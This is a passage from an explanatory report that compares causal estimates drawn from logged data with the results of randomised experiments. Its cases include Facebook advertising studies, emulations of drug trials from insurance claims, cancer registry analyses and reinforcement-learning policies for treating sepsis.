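The method assumes that future patients will resemble those in the records, and a simulator that passes the test may still be wrong. The test is especially weak for world models trained on human logs, because a model that reproduces the log's frequencies perfectly can never fail. The same log could have come from people who had no hidden reasons for their actions, and in that case the model would be correct. The test can find errors in a simulator that experts built, or in a model that learned its log badly, but it can't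 detect a bias that the model learned from the log. To detect that bias, a developer needs a placebo outcome or some randomised actions.

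## Comparisons with experiments in advertising and medicine

The checks described so far can show that a particular estimate is wrong, but not how often estimates from logs are wrong. The job-training debate can't show this either, because it concerns a single programme and, in Dehejia and Wahba's version, only 185 trainees. Researchers in advertising and medicine have since made hundreds of comparisons between estimates from records and experimental results. Their findings range from close agreement to estimates more than 500 times too large.

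### How an advertising platform chooses who sees an ad

When a Facebook page has room for an ad, the company's software holds an auction. It ranks the competing ads by the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, and the quality of the ad. To find out whether a campaign worked, an advertiser might compare the people who saw the ad with people who were eligible but didn't see it. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, give three reasons why this is misleading:

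- People have to visit Facebook to see the ad. Someone on holiday may be spending less time on Facebook and also shopping less online.
- As a campaign runs, the software learns which users tend to buy and favours them in later auctions.
- Other advertisers compete for the same people. If one of them bids heavily for mothers, mothers become less likely to see the first advertiser's ad.

An experiment avoids these problems. Facebook randomly assigns users to a test group, who can see the ad, or a control group, who can't. If the ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook shows the second-placed ad, which is what that person would have seen without the campaign.

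Only some of the test group see the ad. In one two-week campaign by a retailer, 0.045% of the test group and 0.033% of the control group bought something online. The difference of 0.012 percentage points must come from the 37% of the test group who saw the ad, so the average effect on them was 0.012 / 0.37, or about 0.033 percentage points. The ad raised their purchase rate from roughly 0.046% to 0.079%. This relative increase, which advertisers call the lift, was 73%, calculated from unrounded figures.

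People in the test group who did not see the ad bought at a rate of 0.025%. Comparing them with the people in that group who saw it would have given a lift of 216%. The gap between the two was 0.054 percentage points, of which the ad caused 0.033. The other 0.021 came from existing differences between the users who saw the ad and those who did not.

### Fifteen campaigns

Gordon and colleagues studied 15 campaigns from 2015, each with between 2 million and 140 million users. They set aside each campaign's control group and tried to recover the experimental lift from the test group alone. Their methods included regression, propensity score matching, stratification and combinations of these. The fullest set of variables covered age, gender, friends, devices, neighbourhood, Facebook activity and a composite score built from Facebook's own data.

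The table shows the lift in purchases for four of the campaigns. The unadjusted figures come from the purchase rates in the paper. (The paper's own unadjusted figures are about 100 points higher, apparently because they give the ratio of the two rates and not the increase.)

| Campaign | Share of test group who saw the ad | Experimental lift | Unadjusted lift | Five methods, all variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
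| Study 1 | 76% | 30% | 119% | 49% to 94% |
| Study 4 (the retailer above) | 37% | 73% | 216% | 37% to 100% |
| Study 9 | 7% | 2.4% | about 3,950% | 1,306% to 1,724% |
| Study 15 | 81% | 2.4% | 25% | −14% to −12% |

In Study 9, the software showed the ad to a small group who would have bought about 40 times as often as everyone else even without seeing it, and no method came close to removing that difference. In Study 15, the adjustments overcorrected and implied that the ad had made customers less likely to buy, so an advertiser can't correct for the bias by discounting every estimate. In seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three.

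Matching had made the two groups very similar in their recorded characteristics, so the usual balance check did not reveal the errors. Gordon and colleagues also calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain them. In Study 4, a factor about as informative as the neighbourhood data would have been enough. In some other campaigns, the factor would have had to explain more than all the recorded variables combined.

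### Better data and newer methods

Fifteen campaigns might be unrepresentative, and richer data might have closed the gap. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) therefore used a random sample of 663 large US experiments that ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020, with 1,673 measured outcomes. The data included more than 5,000 variables for each user, among them interests, past dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's prediction of how the user would respond, which is an input to the auction.

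They compared stratification on the propensity score with double machine learning, a doubly robust method that fits its models on one part of the data and applies them to another. Both methods used neural networks. The table gives the median lift for each type of outcome.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Stratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product | 29% | 83% | 173% |
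| Middle steps, such as adding it to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying it | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning's estimates differed significantly from the experimental results in about three-quarters of cases. For final steps, the median error was 57 percentage points, more than ten times the median lift. The method usually improved on the unadjusted comparison, but it removed at least four-fifths of the bias in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the type of outcome.

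The estimates were more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also more accurate when few people would have bought without the ad, which leaves less room for selection bias. Even in these cases, the average error was large.

Gordon and colleagues blame missing data more than the models. Facebook's software updates its predictions throughout a campaign, but the researchers had only the prediction from the first auction for each user. Platforms typically don't keep all the details of every auction, because storage and engineering would be very expensive. A lack of overlap is probably not the main problem, since similar users often differ in whether they see an ad, because one scrolls further down the page or an advertiser has used up its daily budget.

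A 2021 study by Tunuguntla, which Gordon and colleagues cite, supports the explanation that the missing auction data were the problem. Tunuguntla built his own system for bidding on ads and recorded each bid request, and his estimate of the ads' effect agreed with an experiment. But this is only one study, and it also used a different method.

The data in the Facebook studies most closely match the logs that developers might use to train agents. The datasets were digital and very large, and software made many of the decisions. But the data omitted much of the information the software had when it chose an ad.

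### Reproducing drug trials from insurance claims

Medical researchers have had more success with a project called RCT-DUPLICATE. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's attempts to reproduce 32 drug trials using records from US health insurers. Each attempt, called an emulation, copies the trial's rules about who can take part, which treatments to compare and which outcomes to count, then applies them to patients whose doctors chose their treatment.

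The researchers picked trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders appear in insurance claims. They published a plan for each emulation before comparing outcomes. They matched patients who had started one drug with similar patients who had started another, using a propensity score based on more than 100 characteristics. If the trial had used a placebo, they compared the drug with another that they expected to have no effect on the outcome.

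Adjustment sometimes made a large difference. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87, meaning heart attacks and similar events occurred at a 13% lower rate with the drug. The unadjusted ratio in the insurance records was 0.57, and matching raised it to 0.82. In other cases there was little bias to remove. In RE-LY, a trial comparing two drugs that prevent blood clots, the ratio was 0.66 in the trial and 0.67 in the unadjusted records.

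The table shows how often the emulations agreed with the trials. The researchers classified an emulation as close if it could reproduce the main features of the trial's design.

| Measure of agreement | All 32 | 16 close | 16 less close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about statistical significance, fully or in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
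| Estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The close emulations did about as well as one could hope, since even if someone repeated a trial with the same number of patients, the new estimate would fall within the first trial's 95% interval only about 83% of the time.

One reason for caution is that the researchers defined "close" after the project had begun producing results, so the definition may partly reflect which emulations succeeded. Another is that removing one or two unusual trials changes the overall correlation to anything from 0.44 to 0.86. However, the researchers completed two emulations before the trial results were public, and both agreed with the trials on all three yes-or-no measures.

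### Why the question had to match

Some of the disagreements arose because the trial and its emulation from patient records estimated different effects. In IMPACT, a trial for chronic lung disease, patients had to stop their existing treatment when the trial began. The result therefore mixed the effect of the new drug with the effect of stopping the old one, and doctors rarely stop treatment that way in ordinary practice. The trial found a benefit (hazard ratio 0.85), whereas the emulation suggested harm (hazard ratio 1.13).

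Three other trials started treatment in hospital after a heart attack or a similar emergency. Insurance claims don't record drugs given in hospital, so the emulations could follow patients only after discharge. They missed the early days, when the drugs seem to have had much of their effect, and excluded everyone who had died in hospital.

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, examined 29 of the pairs. Three features of the trials accounted for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance: stopping an existing treatment, starting in hospital, and testing a drug whose effect takes time to appear. Patients in ordinary practice often stop taking such drugs too soon. But the researchers call the analysis exploratory, and they chose this combination of features from 1,024 using only 29 pairs, so the fit may be partly luck.

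Unrecorded reasons for choosing a drug probably biased the emulations too. Three trials found that certain diabetes drugs had almost no effect on heart disease, with hazard ratios between 0.98 and 1.02. The emulations compared these drugs with a much cheaper class and gave ratios between 0.81 and 0.90. The researchers had expected this bias because insurance claims contain little information about patients' income and social circumstances.

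RCT-DUPLICATE also gives some evidence about placebo tests. The researchers checked most of their emulations against additional outcomes where they already knew roughly what to expect, such as a drug having no effect on pneumonia. About five in six of these checks gave the expected answer. But six emulations had main estimates that differed from the trial result by more than chance would explain, and five of those, including the IMPACT emulation, had passed their checks. Such a check can reveal differences between patients, but not that the trial was designed to answer a different question.

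*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a larger review, found the same general pattern but lower correlations. It covered 106 pairs of emulations and trials, including 29 from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close emulations. In two emulations that agreed poorly, 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial.

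Almost all these researchers already knew the trial's result, and only 17 of the 49 studies in the review had a public protocol. They may have favoured analyses that matched the trial, or not published those that didn't. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 cases in which the observational study came before the trial. The observational estimates for mortality were on average 31% more favourable than the trial estimates. Most of those older studies did not copy a trial's design, so they may exaggerate the effect of knowing the result in advance.

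### Cancer registries

Matching a trial's eligibility rules is not enough to reproduce its result when the records omit what doctors considered in choosing treatments. Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, tried to reproduce 141 cancer trials from a national registry. The correlation between the registry and trial results was 0.17 before adjustment and at most 0.26 afterwards. For 57 of the 92 trials that found no significant difference in survival between treatments, the adjusted registry analysis found one.

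The registry records each tumour in detail but not laboratory results or how well the patient could cope with daily life. Doctors use the missing information to decide who can tolerate an aggressive treatment, and it helps predict who will survive. The registry doesn't name the chemotherapy drugs, so some comparisons did not address the same question as the trial. The results can't show how much each gap contributed.

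The correlations in the registry and insurance studies are not directly comparable, because a correlation tends to be higher when the true effects vary more from trial to trial, and because Kumar and colleagues did not select trials for having well-recorded confounders. Still, a large sample was not enough to make the registry analyses agree with the trials. The median registry analysis had 6,543 patients, compared with 396 in the median trial.

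### Treatment policies for sepsis

All the comparisons so far concern the effect of a single choice, but a policy that treats a patient over several days is harder to check. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of fluids and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes how the system uses patients' records to sort them into 750 states, estimates the value of 25 treatments in each state, and picks the treatment with the highest value.

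Its developers judged the policy by off-policy evaluation. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) shows how this method can give a very bad policy a high score. Suppose half of all patients are mildly ill, doctors leave them untreated, and 95% of them survive. Doctors treat all the critically ill patients. A policy of never treating anyone matches only the records of the mildly ill, so the critically ill get a weight of zero. The weighted average then puts survival at 95%, even though the policy would leave every critically ill patient untreated.

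In a 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the developers said they saw no sign that the policy favoured the least sick patients. They agreed that the records provide little evidence where the policy and the doctors differ, whichever is right, and that their estimator may be biased. The lack of evidence is a serious limitation because a policy can improve on doctors only where it differs from them.

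Rare treatments are another problem, as they were in the ICU-Sepsis benchmark. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a 2019 critique arguing that the learning method may recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. Many of these patients die despite the usual treatments, so a rare treatment can look better because a few patients happened to survive it.

Later policies faced similar difficulties. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reports that a successor, AI Clinician II, outperformed doctors and the original system by three off-policy evaluation methods. The researchers capped the importance weights at 10 billion, a sign of the instability described earlier.

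*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues more simply that following its policy could save lives, because fewer patients died when doctors' doses were close to those the policy recommended. But the same pattern could appear even if the dose had no effect. If severity is unrecorded, as in the server example, doctors may give sicker patients more of a drug while the policy recommends an ordinary dose for everyone. Deaths will then be concentrated among patients whose doctors departed from the policy.

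### When to give vasopressin

More recent work addresses the narrower question of when to add the drug vasopressin to the usual treatment for septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors, examines OVISS, a 2025 policy that researchers developed and tested on the records of more than 14,000 patients. They projected that following the policy would multiply the odds of death by 0.81. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a smaller benefit, with a relative risk of death of 0.95 and a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, the OVISS figure implies that about 35% would die under the policy, compared with 38% based on the trials' average.

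The trials don't refute OVISS, because they tested the drug and not the policy's choice of when to give it. Timing might matter. In VASST, a trial of 778 patients, vasopressin did not reduce deaths overall, but among less severely ill patients, 26.5% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those who did not (*Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*). However, an effect in one subgroup can easily be due to chance.

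Severity can also distort studies of timing. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk* (2026) used intensive-care records of patients who also had cirrhosis, a liver disease. Among those who received vasopressin early, 33% later needed a machine to do the work of their kidneys, compared with 22% of the others. Adjusting for recorded differences reduced the odds ratio from 1.74 to 1.37. The remaining difference could be due to chance, real harm or unrecorded severity, and the records aren't enough to determine which.

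A randomised trial could show whether starting vasopressin earlier helps. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, or VASSPR, describes one in which hospitals switch between two rules. Under one, doctors add vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and under the other they wait until it reaches 0.4. Doctors can still depart from the rule for a particular patient. People wrote both rules, so the trial does not test a learned policy. Testing OVISS itself would require randomising whether doctors receive its recommendations.

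The best way to step up treatment for septic shock was still uncertain as of July 2026, according to *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

### What went with success

| Case | Who chose the action | What the records left out | Match with the experiment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook ads | Auction software, and users through their browsing | Most details of each auction | Same users, ads and dates | Poor |
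| Insurance claims, close emulations | Doctors choosing which drug to start | Income and some clinical details | Close | Good |
| Insurance claims, other emulations | Doctors choosing which drug to start | The same, and sometimes drugs given in hospital | Partial | Mixed |
| Cancer registry | Doctors and patients choosing a treatment | Fitness, laboratory results and names of drugs | Partial | Weak |
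| Sepsis policies | Doctors adjusting doses as patients changed | Some of what doctors saw at the bedside | No experiment on the same policy | Unknown |

The Facebook results show that estimates from logged data can be wrong even when they address the same question as an experiment. Each comparison used the same people, ad and dates as its experiment, so differences in design can't explain the errors. A shortage of data can't explain them either, since the larger study had 7.9 billion records. The drug trial emulations did best when they matched the trial's question and the records also covered the main reasons for choosing a drug.

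How the treatment was chosen probably mattered too. A doctor deciding between two similar drugs may have only a slight reason to prefer one, so the patients who get each drug start out fairly alike. Facebook's software aims ads at the people most likely to buy, so those who see an ad differ from those who don't. The effects of ads are also small, so even modest selection can outweigh them.

These features tend to occur together, so it is hard to say which matters most. RCT-DUPLICATE chose trials that combined measurable outcomes, recorded confounders and suitable comparison drugs. A more informative project would vary these features separately, for example by hiding some of the recorded confounders in the close emulations and measuring how much the agreement falls.

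These results suggest that a developer should trust a log more when staff choose between two similar ways of handling a routine request than when they choose certain customers for special treatment. If software makes the choices, the developer can also save the software's inputs and the probability it gave to each action. Few companies have to store as many decisions as Facebook, so the storage should usually be affordable.

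None of these collections is a random sample of the questions people might want to answer from logs. The larger Facebook study included only advertisers who had chosen to run big experiments, and RCT-DUPLICATE selected trials that looked feasible to reproduce. So we can't conclude that, in general, 75% of medical estimates are right or 75% of advertising estimates are wrong. These comparisons also require an experiment, so they leave out decisions that are too dangerous to randomise, such as the clerk's payment approvals.
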